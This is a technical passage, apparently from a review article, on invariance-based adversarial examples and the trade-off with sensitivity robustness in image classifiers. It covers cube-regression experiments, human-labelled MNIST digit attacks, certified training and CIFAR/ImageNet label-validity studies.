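The invariance attack $D_{\text{inv}}$ starts with the direction that changes the correct answer fastest and removes the part that affects the network's prediction. A small step in the resulting direction moves the true corner but leaves the prediction unchanged. The sensitivity attack $D_{\text{sen}}$ starts with the direction that changes the prediction fastest and removes the part that affects the correct answer, so a small step changes only the prediction. Level Set Traversal used a similar subtraction to keep a classifier's confidence in "goose" steady, but it had to move toward a chosen target photograph because nobody can compute the oracle's gradient for photographs.

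A network can respond correctly to every real motion of the cube and still be open to both attacks. Suppose a picture has two pixels and the correct answer depends only on the first, so that $\nabla\mathcal{O} = (1, 0)$. The network responds correctly to the first pixel but also responds to the second, with $\nabla N = (1, 2)$. Then $D_{\text{inv}} = (0.8, -0.4)$. A step of $D_{\text{inv}}$ changes the correct answer by 0.8 but leaves the network's output the same, because its responses to the two pixels, $0.8$ and $2\times(-0.4)$, cancel. An attacker can therefore use the network's oversensitivity to the second pixel to offset its response to a real change in the first.

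Both attack directions vanish when the network's gradient equals the oracle's, so a network can have both kinds of robustness. The two conflict when training pushes the network's gradient towards zero while the oracle's gradient isn't zero.

To measure vulnerability across all nine outputs, Avrutskiy calculates the most damaging small change in three cases. Sensitivity vulnerability allows only changes that leave the correct answer fixed, and invariance vulnerability allows only those that leave the prediction fixed. Maximum vulnerability has no restriction, so it also counts cases where the network responds to a real change but too weakly. A vulnerability of 18% means that the error grows by roughly 18% of the coordinates' typical spread for each unit of $L_2$ length. A change of length 1 spread equally over every pixel shifts each by only 0.024. These figures are rates for very small changes,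 so they don't measure how many invariance examples exist at larger distances.

### The same noise in larger networks

Avrutskiy trained five networks on pictures with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.055$, drawing new noise at the start of each pass through the training data. The table gives the error and vulnerabilities on clean pictures, with the error also expressed as a percentage of the typical spread of the coordinates.

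| Weights (millions) | Test error | Sensitivity, training | Sensitivity, test | Invariance, training | Invariance, test | Maximum, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.17% | 24.3% | 24.3% | 18.6% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| 1.5 | 1.93% | 20.3% | 20.4% | 16.9% | 17.0% | 21.1% |
| 4 | 2.47% | 16.5% | 17.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 18.3% |
| 12 | 3.98% | 12.6% | 15.6% | 16.0% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| 20 | 4.91% | 8.2% | 15.7% | 18.0% | 16.8% | 25.1% |

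The network with 4 million weights was the most robust overall. In larger networks, sensitivity kept falling on the training pictures, but on test pictures it levelled off at just under 16%, and invariance vulnerability started to rise. The largest network was slightly more vulnerable overall than the smallest. Its errors were also much higher than with noise-free training, which gave a test error of 0.45% with 12 million weights.

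In the largest network, sensitivity vulnerability was 8.2% on training pictures and 15.7% on test pictures. Avrutskiy interprets the gap as "pockets of invariance" around the training pictures. The copied answer requires the network's output to be constant near each picture but different for different cubes, and small networks can't fit such a function. The function resembles the staircase in the two-point example, which is flat at the training inputs and steep between them.

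The main evidence for pockets is the sensitivity figures, which show that the largest network responds less to meaningless changes near its training pictures. If it also failed to respond to real changes there, invariance vulnerability should be higher on training pictures than on test pictures. It was only slightly higher, at 18.0% versus 16.8%, or 16.0% versus 15.6% in the network with 12 million weights, and the tables give no error bars. The largest network also had two extra layers and a slightly different training schedule, so size wasn't the only difference. The next-largest network, without the extra layers, showed the same pattern more weakly.

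### Increasing the noise

Avrutskiy then kept the network at 4 million weights and varied $\sigma$ from 0.005 to 0.17. The error on clean pictures rose steadily with the noise, while sensitivity vulnerability fell across the whole range. From about $\sigma = 0.1$, invariance attacks became more effective and overall vulnerability began to rise. The most robust network was trained with $\sigma = 0.095$.

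He got a similar result without noise by adding a penalty on the network's derivatives in random directions, much like the term $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$ above. As he strengthened this penalty, both kinds of vulnerability fell until maximum vulnerability reached its lowest value of 18%. Beyond that point, invariance attacks dominated and maximum vulnerability rose. This supports the flattening explanation, because penalizing the gradient directly produced the same turning point.

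Some flattening can reduce both vulnerabilities because oversensitivity helps an invariance attack hide a real change. The two-pixel example shows how the effect can reverse with more flattening. The first row below is the network described earlier. In the second, training has reduced the unwanted response from 2 to 0.5. In the third, further flattening has also reduced the wanted response from 1 to 0.3. Each vulnerability is the error that builds up per unit of $L_2$ length.

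| Network's gradient | Sensitivity | Invariance | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 0.89 | 2 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

On the cube task, the correct coordinates change continuously as the cube moves, so the turning point isn't a noise level at which pictures suddenly get a different label. At $\sigma = 0.095$, the noise has a total length of 3.9, but the part in the six relevant directions is still only about 0.23 long. Noise can therefore make a network too unresponsive even when most of that noise is irrelevant to the correct answer.

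### Matching the oracle's derivatives

Avrutskiy's remedy is to replace the target of zero with the oracle's actual response. For a picture on the data manifold and a direction $D$, the added loss is

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial N}{\partial D} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{O}}{\partial D}\right\rVert^2.$$

If $D$ is meaningless speckle, the oracle's derivative is zero and the network's output should not change. If $D$ looks partly like a motion of the cube, the output should change by the matching amount. Covering all 1,681 directions for every picture at every step would take a lot of computation, so Avrutskiy draws random directions and assigns each picture new ones after every pass through the data. He uses both smooth and finer patterns, because training on the smooth patterns alone left the network misaligned with the oracle on fine detail.

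He also trains the network on its derivatives along the six motions of the cube. This training alone makes a network about five times as accurate on clean pictures but doesn't make it robust, since a perturbation of $L_2$ length 0.02 can remove most of the gain. The network learns from the random directions how to respond to pictures that the drawing program would never produce.

This comparison uses test pictures and, for the Gaussian networks, the earlier noise level of 0.055.

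| Weights (millions) | Error, Gaussian noise | Error, matched derivatives | Maximum vulnerability, Gaussian noise | Maximum vulnerability, matched derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.17% | 3.69% | 24.7% | 23.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.93% | 1.33% | 21.1% | 18.7% |
| 4 | 2.47% | 0.77% | 18.3% | 14.0% |
| 12 | 3.98% | 0.59% | 19.6% | 12.1% |
| 20 | 4.91% | 0.46% | 25.1% | 7.9% |

With matched derivatives, larger networks became more accurate and more robust, and their vulnerability stayed nearly the same on training and test data. In the largest network, invariance vulnerability fell to 7.5%. The smallest network gained little robustness and became less accurate, so the method depends on having enough weights to fit a harder target. Some trade-off between accuracy and robustness also remained within each network. The errors in the table were measured after a final training pass without the robustness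 terms. This pass made the networks three to four times as accurate but slightly less robust.

Avrutskiy's main claim is that matching derivatives makes a network twice as robust and five times as accurate as the best result from training for invariance. He bases this on a comparison between his network of 20 million weights and a Gaussian-trained network of 4 million. When both networks had 4 million weights, matching derivatives reduced maximum vulnerability by about a quarter and the error by about two thirds, compared with training on Gaussian noise of 0.055. The larger Gaussian-trained networks did worse at that noise level, but Avrutskiy varied the noise only for the network with 4 million weights, so he didn't establish the best noise level for the others.

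So far the derivatives matched only at clean pictures. Avrutskiy also matched second derivatives, which describe how the correct response changes as a picture moves away from the manifold, and tested the networks under noise of up to $\sigma = 0.25$. In heavy noise, the network trained to match only first derivatives became less accurate than the best Gaussian-trained network. The network that also matched second derivatives was more accurate than the Gaussian-trained one at every noise level tested.

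For this test he recalculated the oracle's answer for each noisy picture, since noise can change which cube is closest. Every network, including the one trained on Gaussian noise, scored better against the recalculated answers than against the copied ones, so the copied answers had understated the networks' accuracy.

The method needs a data manifold that a computer can generate and differentiate. Avrutskiy suggests using the method to reconstruct the shapes of tiny crystals from diffraction patterns, where a known set of parameters describes the shape. He also suggests learning the parameters with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the pictures from that list. Errors in the learned manifold would then become errors in the training target.

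### From cube coordinates to classes

The cube results come from one author, who used synthetic pictures and simple fully connected networks. The task was also regression, which matters because almost any movement of the cube changes its correct coordinates, so a flat response is wrong at every training picture. In digit classification, a 3 remains a 3 when its strokes shift a little, so a flat response is correct until the picture crosses the boundary into another class. Flattening causes an invariance-based adversarial example only if it extends past that boundary.

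Matching derivatives doesn't transfer directly to classification, because a class label is constant except at the boundary, where it jumps and has no derivative. Away from the boundary, the oracle's derivative is zero, so matching it would train the network to be flat. A version for classifiers would need a target that changes gradually, such as the share of people who read a digit as a 3.

Larger noise can also affect classifiers in a way the small-noise calculation misses. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ nearly always moves a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, by an $L_2$ distance of about 2.8. If every training image is noisy, the network trains on practically no images closer to the original than that. Kireev and colleagues tested the effect by adding different amounts of noise to 1,000 test images. A classifier trained entirely on images with $\sigma = 0.05$ had its lowest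 loss at almost that noise level, and a higher loss on images with more or less noise.

They call this $\sigma$-overfitting and found that leaving half of each training batch clean reduced it. The table gives accuracy on clean images and on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and compression. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The researchers chose the noise level separately for each method.

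| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

On ImageNet-100, adding noise to every image did slightly more harm than good even at the best level Kireev and colleagues tried, $\sigma = 0.001$. Keeping half the images clean didn't fully prevent overfitting, since the loss still peaked at an intermediate noise level. Adversarial training with a small bound showed no such overfitting. They think this may be because its changes to the images were much smaller, with an $L_2$ length of at most 0.1.

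This also affects the comparison on the cube task. Avrutskiy added noise to every picture, and he gives overfitting to the noise level as one reason his larger networks became less accurate on clean pictures. Keeping half the pictures clean might have produced a stronger baseline. Kireev and colleagues also found that a direct gradient penalty could not account for the accuracy gains from noise augmentation in their classifiers, even though the two are equivalent for small enough noise. A gradient penalty came close to reproducing the effect of noise on the cube task, but it may not do so on photographs.

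Noise training benefits classifiers in some ways. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an ImageNet classifier with a different noise level for each image, up to $\sigma = 0.4$. Its accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% on images with Gaussian noise, and from 45.0% to 52.6% on average across the corruptions they tested. But accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on altered contrast. A flattened network might respond too weakly when fog makes an object fainter, but they didn't test that explanation. These losses aren't invariance examples, because fog and altered contrast don't change the correct label.

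Ford and colleagues also found that noise training gave moderate protection against small worst-case changes, and they explain this with a linear classifier, whose boundary between classes is flat. If a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies of an image get the wrong answer, the nearest error lies at an $L_2$ distance of

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.1$, reducing the error rate in noise from 10% to 1% moves the nearest error from a distance of 0.13 to 0.23. The neural networks they tested mostly followed this relationship closely. Training on noise therefore moves the classifier's boundary away from the training images, which is an improvement until it passes the true boundary. Ford and colleagues assume throughout that noise never changes the correct label, so their measurements can't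 show when that happens.

Their results also show a gap like the one between training and test pictures on the cube task. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on test images with the same noise. It had learned to give steady answers around its training images but not around images in general. This makes pockets of invariance plausible in classifiers, but it isn't direct evidence of them, because both measurements rely on the assumption that noise doesn't change an image's label.

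The effects of noise also depend on whether it changes during training. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trained some CIFAR-10 classifiers with noise redrawn for every batch and others with noise added once, before training. They measured bias, which is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of networks trained on different samples of the data, and variance, which is how much those predictions differ. When they redrew the noise, variance rose and then fell as the noise level increased, as it does in adversarial training with larger bounds. When they kept the noise fixed, variance only rose. Bias increased with the noise level in both cases.

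The gradient calculation may explain why the two procedures differ. The penalty appears only after averaging over many noisy copies of the same image. With fixed noise, the network trains on only one noisy copy of each image and can fit it without its output becoming flat around the original. Training on a dataset with fixed noise is therefore a poor substitute for adding fresh noise throughout training. Yu and colleagues didn't measure gradients or test for invariance examples, so this explanation remains an inference.

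None of these classifier experiments altered an image until its true label changed and then checked whether a noise-trained network's prediction also changed. No such test with human-supplied labels appears to have been published for a classifier whose training images were altered only by Gaussian noise. The closest human-labelled tests used handwritten digits and networks trained to withstand worst-case changes.

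## Handwritten digits changed within the range a model was trained to ignore

A test for invariance-based adversarial examples on digits needs digits altered within the training bound, people to label them, and several networks to compare. Jacobsen and colleagues ran the first such test for their 2019 workshop paper. The same five researchers extended it in 2020 (Tramèr and colleagues), adding a larger bound, hand-made examples and a network with proven robustness.

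The experiments used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand large perturbations, and many researchers thought robustness on it was nearly solved. The bounds on MNIST are 0.3 or 0.4, while the usual bound on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. MNIST is therefore the dataset where training bounds are most likely to extend past the true boundary between classes.

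### Turning an 8 into a 3

The automated attack starts from a test digit, say an 8, and works as follows:

1. Collect all the training digits that have a different label.
2. Make many versions of each one by rotating it by up to 20 degrees, shifting it by up to 6 pixels, shearing it by up to 20% and resizing it by up to 50%. A 3 should still be a 3 after any of these changes.
3. Pick the version that is closest to the 8 under the chosen norm.
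4. Change the 8 towards that version, either with as few pixels as possible or within $\varepsilon$.

The second step matters because pixel distances depend heavily on position. A 3 written slightly to the left of the 8 differs from it along almost every stroke, but a 3 directly on top of the 8 may differ only where the 8 closes its loops.

One version of the attack, which uses the $L_0$ norm, marks the pixels where the two digits differ by more than 0.5, groups them into clusters, and tries every combination of clusters. In the example Tramèr and colleagues illustrate, three clusters gave eight candidates, and changing one cluster was enough to turn the 8 into a 3. To avoid inspecting every candidate by eye, they used a network trained to generate digits, which scored how plausible each candidate was as a member of its new class. This step halved the number of changed pixels on average.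 The successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

The $L_\infty$ version is simpler because each pixel has its own limit, so the attack can move every pixel towards the target at once. The researchers restricted it to pairs of digits that gave convincing results, such as turning a 1 into a 7 or a 4. With a bound of 0.4, a black pixel can rise to 40% brightness, but a white pixel can't fall below 60%. An attacker can therefore draw a visible new stroke but can't erase an old one, so changes that only add strokes should be easiest. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of classes were easier to attack than others, which makes it hard to choose one safe bound for a whole dataset.

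The search for altered digits doesn't use a classifier. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers made one set of altered digits and tested every network on it. This probably understates how vulnerable each network is, because an attacker with access to a particular network could keep altering digits until the network misclassified one.

One of the researchers also tried to turn 50 random test digits into different digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the bound.

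### How people labelled the altered digits

Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified. The labels were unanimous for 98 of the 100 unmodified test digits, and over 90% of people agreed on each of the other two. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the altered digit agreed on a new label.

| Allowed change | New label, automated examples | New label, hand-made examples |
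|---|---|---|
| Few pixels ($L_0$) | 55% | not reported |
| $L_\infty$, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 21% | 26% |
| $L_\infty$, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ | 37% | 88% |

The jump from 26% to 88% for hand-made examples shows how quickly it becomes easier to change a digit's true label as the bound grows. At 0.3, a new stroke can have at most 30% brightness and the old ones keep at least 70%. At 0.4, these limits are 40% and 60%. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every pixel of every digit the same mid-grey, so no classifier could recover the original digits. The 88% result also shows that the automated attack misses most of the label changes possible at 0.4.

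The reported counts are not quite consistent. Tramèr and colleagues write that people agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100 few-pixel examples, agreed on the original label for 34, and reached no consensus on 18, which makes 107. The workshop paper gives 48, 34 and 18, which makes 100, but its table lists a success rate of 55%. For the $L_\infty$ attack, it reports that 14 digits met the 70% threshold but gives a success rate of 21%. Both papers used the most common answer to choose the digits for testing networks, so the higher figures probably include ambiguous digits whose most common answer was a new label but fell short of 70%.

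Each altered digit also received few judgements. Forty people labelled 50 digits each, giving 2,000 judgements across at least 350 digits. If this was the whole study, each digit received fewer than six judgements on average.

### How often the networks agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues then ran six networks on the automated examples whose label had changed. The undefended network was a ResNet-18. Two others used the kind of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues introduced, one with an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.3 and the other with an $L_2$ bound of 2. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") compares the input with what a generative model of each digit can produce, and Binary-ABS does the same after making every pixel black or white. The sparse classifier uses a Fourier transform to filter out changes to a few pixels.

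In the table, the "agreement" columns show how often each network gave the new label that people chose. The "withstands" columns show each network's accuracy under ordinary sensitivity attacks, scored against the original label.

| Network | Agreement, few pixels | Agreement, $\varepsilon=0.3$ | Agreement, $\varepsilon=0.4$ | Withstands, 25 pixels | Withstands, $\varepsilon=0.3$ | Withstands, $\varepsilon=0.4$ |
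|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* | 45% | 8% | 0% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% | 43% | 8% | 0% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% | 63% | 77% | 60% |
| Adversarial training, $L_\infty$ | 56%* | 0% | 16%* | 0% | 92% | 7% |
| Adversarial training, $L_2$ | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* | 40% | 1% | 0% |

An asterisk marks changes outside the range the defence was designed for. Tramèr and colleagues don't count these as attacks on the defence. On unmodified digits, all six networks matched people's labels 99% of the time.

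The undefended network agreed with people most often in all three tests, but it still missed the new label on two thirds of the examples at 0.3. By contrast, the network adversarially trained at 0.3 withstood 92% of ordinary attacks at that bound but recognised none of the digits whose correct label had changed. Binary-ABS did almost as well on ordinary attacks and also recognised none of the changed digits.

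Among the defended networks, greater robustness to few-pixel attacks did not always come with fewer matches with human labels. Binary-ABS withstood these attacks better than any other network, yet its labels on few-pixel examples matched people's more often than the $L_2$-trained network's did. The $L_\infty$-trained network had no protection against few-pixel attacks, but its labels still matched people's much less often than the undefended network's did.

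Agreement is mostly higher at 0.4 than at 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues explain that this is because each column includes only digits whose label changed. Digits whose label changed after a smaller alteration are harder for a network to classify correctly, because a small alteration is less likely to change its prediction.

The percentages fit totals of 55, 21 and 37 examples, so at a bound of 0.3 the undefended network agreed with people on 7 of 21 digits and the $L_\infty$-trained network on none. If neither network was really better, the chance that all seven digits would favour the same one is $2 \times (1/2)^7$, or about 1.6%. This is fairly good evidence that these two networks differ. The undefended network and ABS differ by only four digits at the same bound, which could easily be chance.

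The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of undefended network. In the 2019 workshop paper, Jacobsen and colleagues reported that their undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the few-pixel examples and none of the $L_\infty$ examples. In the 2020 paper, those figures were 80% and 33%. The defended networks had the same few-pixel scores in both papers, so ABS and the $L_\infty$-trained network did slightly better on those examples than the 2019 undefended network. The 2020 paper doesn't explain the change, so its finding that every defended network does worse than an undefended one needs support from a more controlled comparison.

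### Larger training bounds

Tramèr and colleagues trained two series of networks with the same architecture, changing only the bound on the training perturbations within each series. In the first, the $L_\infty$ bound ranged from 0 to 0.4. The second series, for few-pixel changes, used bounds from 0 to 15 on the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. In both series, networks trained with larger bounds agreed less often with people on the invariance examples.

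The same networks did become more resistant to ordinary attacks, but only up to about the bound used in training:

| Training bound ($L_\infty$) | Withstands attacks at 0.3 | Withstands attacks at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

Excessive invariance extended to larger changes than the training protected against. A network trained at 0.2 had almost no protection against ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet it did worse than an undefended network on invariance examples at 0.3 and above. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained with bounds below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance examples.

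False copied labels can't easily explain this last result. A new stroke with less than 10% brightness would rarely turn one digit into another, so nearly all the labels in that training must have been correct. Something else must make the network less responsive beyond its training range, possibly flattening similar to that seen in the cube experiments, though Tramèr and colleagues didn't measure it. If flattening is the cause, random noise could have a similar effect without ever changing a true label.

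Their experiments don't test this. They sometimes call the perturbations "noise", but every network in this series was trained on the output of a worst-case search, which produces false labels far more often than random noise does. The comparison is also limited to one simple dataset, the same small set of altered digits, and methods published between 2017 and 2019. The comparison does show that, in adversarial training on MNIST, the same change reduces one vulnerability and increases the other.

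### A correct proof and a wrong accuracy

Adversarial training gives no guarantee of robustness, because its search may miss a more damaging change. Certified training replaces the search with a calculation that covers every allowed change at once. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) developed one such method, CROWN-IBP, in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*.

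Its main ingredient is interval bound propagation. Each pixel starts as an interval, such as everything within 0.4 of its original value. The calculation then tracks the range of possible values through each layer of the network. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$ and adds $b$, an interval with centre $c$ and half-width $r$ becomes one with

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $W$. At the end, this gives a lower limit on the margin between the score for the labelled class and the score for each other class. If every lower limit is above zero, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

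Suppose a picture has two pixels, $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.9$, and the margin of "3" over "5" is $2x_2 - x_1 - 0.5$, which is 1.1. If each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the margin can fall by at most $3\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the margin is at least 0.2, so the prediction is certified. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$ it could fall to $-0.1$, so the calculation doesn't rule out a change of prediction.

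In a deep network these limits can be very loose, especially early in training. CROWN-IBP therefore combines them with a second, tighter calculation based on straight-line approximations, and trains the network to do well even at the resulting lower limits. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the first version of the paper reports a verified error of 12.96%, which means that for at least 87% of the test digits, the network provably outputs the dataset's label for every image within 0.4 of the original. Zhang and colleagues reduced the error to 12.06% in a later version.

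Tramèr and colleagues ran the trained network on all 100 automated examples at 0.4, including those that people still read as the original digit. It gave the original label for 96% of them, much as the proof would lead one to expect. But it agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 hand-made examples, it agreed with people on 12%, which is close to guessing among ten digits. (The introduction to their paper gives 60% instead of 63% for the automated examples. The figure of 63% comes from the results section.)

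These numbers are almost exactly what a network that always kept the original label would get. People relabelled 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, so such a network would agree with them on the remaining 63% and 12%.

The proof itself contains no mistake. For a test digit $x$ with label $y$, it establishes that

$$f(x') = y \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le 0.4.$$

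The network is accurate on all those images only if $\mathcal{O}(x') = y$ also holds for each of them. The calculation can't check this because it uses only the network's weights, the original digit and its label. People's answers show that the equality is often false at 0.4. "Verified error" therefore measures error against labels copied from the original digits, and it bounds the true error only when no allowed change alters the true label.

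Where that condition fails, the certificate guarantees an invariance-based adversarial example, and nobody needs to run the network to confirm it. An uncertified network might classify some of the relabelled images correctly.

The same reasoning applies at a bound of 0.3, although Tramèr and colleagues report no test of the certified network there. Zhang and colleagues gave a verified error of 7.46% at that bound, so about 92.5% of test digits have a certificate. The researcher with the image editor changed the label of 13 digits in a random sample of 50, or 26%. Even if every uncertified digit were among those 26%, about 18% of test digits would have both a certificate and a label-changing edit within the bound. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that the problem isn't confined to the largest bound.

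Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple classifier that shows how a network can ignore large changes and still read ordinary digits. It sets every pixel below 0.5 to black and every other pixel to white before classifying the result. This hardly affects test accuracy, because most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white and few digits contain faint but meaningful strokes. It also removes most changes smaller than 0.5. If someone turns a 1 into a 4 with strokes of 40% brightness, the classifier removes those strokes and classifies what remains, which is the original 1.

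Tramèr and colleagues found that adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training made models agree with people more often, but at large bounds they still agreed less often than undefended models did. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) instead considers training against the altered digits.

### Label-changing edits to photographs

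Tramèr and colleagues argue that the same conflict will appear on photographs once networks can withstand larger changes to them. Besides the goldfinch edit, which had an $L_2$ length of 19, they replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of length 22. Random noise of that length again left the subject recognisable. In a similar pair from the workshop paper, removing a tennis ball took a change of length 23.2, while a nearly invisible perturbation had a length of 24.3. Jacobsen and colleagues admit that the tennis ball example is ambiguous because the photograph also contained a strawberry.

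The argument is strongest for small objects. Covering an object that occupies few pixels takes only a small $L_2$ change, however important the object is to the label. A network that ignored every change of that size would also ignore the object's disappearance.

But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Tausani and colleagues studied was trained with an $L_2$ bound of 3, and the pineapple edit is more than six times that length. These edits show that a bound of 19 or more would be unsafe for some photographs, but they don't show that existing ImageNet networks are excessively invariant.

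Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence at smaller $L_\infty$ bounds. Co and colleagues found that a patterned change of 16/255 could make a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues reliably misled human labellers with changes of 25/255, and some researchers were already designing defences to be robust at 32/255. The standard CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255 is well below all of these, and most researchers have assumed it is safe.

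Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that the original label doesn't always fit an image after an attack. They adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 73.71% of the test images under AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of these four labellers, or one confident person, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid.

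Most of the invalid images were ambiguous, so the oracle would presumably return $\bot$. For the other 39%, the network and a majority of the people gave the same wrong answer. These roughly 280 images, or 2.8% of the test set, changed apparent class within the standard bound.

The network's prediction changed along with the people's, so these aren't invariance examples. The benchmark still counted each one as an error. To get a perfect score, a network would have to keep the original label on all 280, which would make each one an invariance example for that network. A high enough score on CIFAR-10 would therefore require excessive invariance, as on MNIST, though for a much smaller share of images.

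Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the attacked test set, assuming they could correctly label every image that the network got right. They propose leaving invalid images out of the benchmark, which raises their network's score to 79.49%. They also report preliminary signs that attacks used during training produce invalid images, so some copied labels may be false even at 8/255. All of these results depend on labels from three members of the research team, and on images that had already fooled one network.

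*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a less formal observation at the same bound. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of possible classes. Most of the audience, like the network under attack, saw a road where the original showed a house, and a mountain where the original showed the sea. We can't tell how common this is from two selected images and a restricted list of answers, but the responses fit the finding on CIFAR-10.

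In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared robust ImageNet networks with people on a larger scale. They took four networks adversarially trained with an $L_\infty$ bound of 4/255 and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed. For example, one might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes.

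Each of the four networks agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the pictures made to expose it. The other participants' majority answer predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The networks' average is low partly because of the design. The two networks compared on each picture always give opposite answers, so each human answer agrees with exactly one of them, and the average over the four has to be 50%. One network could still have scored much higher than the rest, but none did.

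A better measure comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. Their labels matched an individual person's 67.3% of the time on average, whereas people's labels matched each other's 81.3% of the time. Among these networks, the more robust ones didn't match people's labels more often.

This experiment doesn't repeat the digit test, because its generated pictures aren't small alterations of particular photographs. It also included no undefended networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training improved or reduced agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Golan and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which people tended to side with an adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an undefended one. Tramèr and colleagues found the opposite on their digits. Golan and colleagues used images chosen to make networks disagree,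 whereas Tramèr and colleagues changed the true label while keeping the alteration within a bound, so adversarial training could improve agreement with people on the first kind of image while reducing it on the second.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to large changes that leave a network's answer the same. There is also no published equivalent of the digit experiment on photographs, with changes kept within the training bound. Such an experiment would need edits that change the true label, human labels for the edited photographs, and the same network trained with and without the defence.

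## Why a model can ignore the true boundary and still pass its test

The network with certified robustness at 0.4 provably classified at least 87% of ordinary test digits correctly, but it did little better than chance on the hand-altered ones. To explain how a model can be excessively invariant and still have good test accuracy, Tramèr and colleagues built a two-class problem simple enough that they could write down both the true rule and a wrong rule that passes the test.

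### A rule that works only on cleaned data

Each input has a class $z$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and three kinds of feature:

- $x_1 = z/2$, so it is always $0.5$ or $-0.5$. The oracle returns the sign of $x_1$.
- $x_2$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and it equals $z$ with probability $(1+1/k)/2$.
- $d$ weak features are Gaussian, each with mean $z/\sqrt{d}$ and variance $k$.

The constant $k$ controls how well $x_2$ and the weak features predict the class. $k$ is large across all the inputs that the oracle can label. With $k = 100$, $x_2$ matches the class only 50.5% of the time. But people who build datasets tend to leave out unusual inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues model this by lowering $k$ to $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is small. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $x_2$ matches the class 95.5% of the time.

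They call a feature like $x_2$ overly robust because it predicts the label in the dataset and keeps predicting the same label under changes large enough to alter the true one. As an example from MNIST, they suggest the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This count is presumably a poor guide to whether an arbitrary drawing is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good sign of one, and changes of 0.4 per pixel barely affect it.

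Suppose a model outputs the sign of $x_2$ and ignores everything else. Here is what happens to the input $(x_1, x_2) = (0.5, 1)$:

| Input | Largest change to a feature | True label | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5,\ 1)$ | none | positive | positive |
| $(0.5,\ 0.01)$ | 0.99 | positive | positive |
| $(-0.01,\ 1)$ | 0.51 | negative | positive |

The last row is an invariance example. The model is 95.5% accurate on clean test data, and no attack of up to 0.99 lowers its accuracy if the evaluator keeps the original labels. If the evaluator uses the oracle's labels instead, the model's accuracy under such attacks is zero, because an attacker can always push $x_1$ across zero.

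Adversarial training with a bound of 0.99 would favour the model that follows $x_2$. A model that correctly follows $x_1$ would score zero in training, because the adversarial search would move $x_1$ across zero without changing the label. With a bound below 0.5, the model that follows $x_1$ would score 100% and the one that follows $x_2$ only 95.5%.

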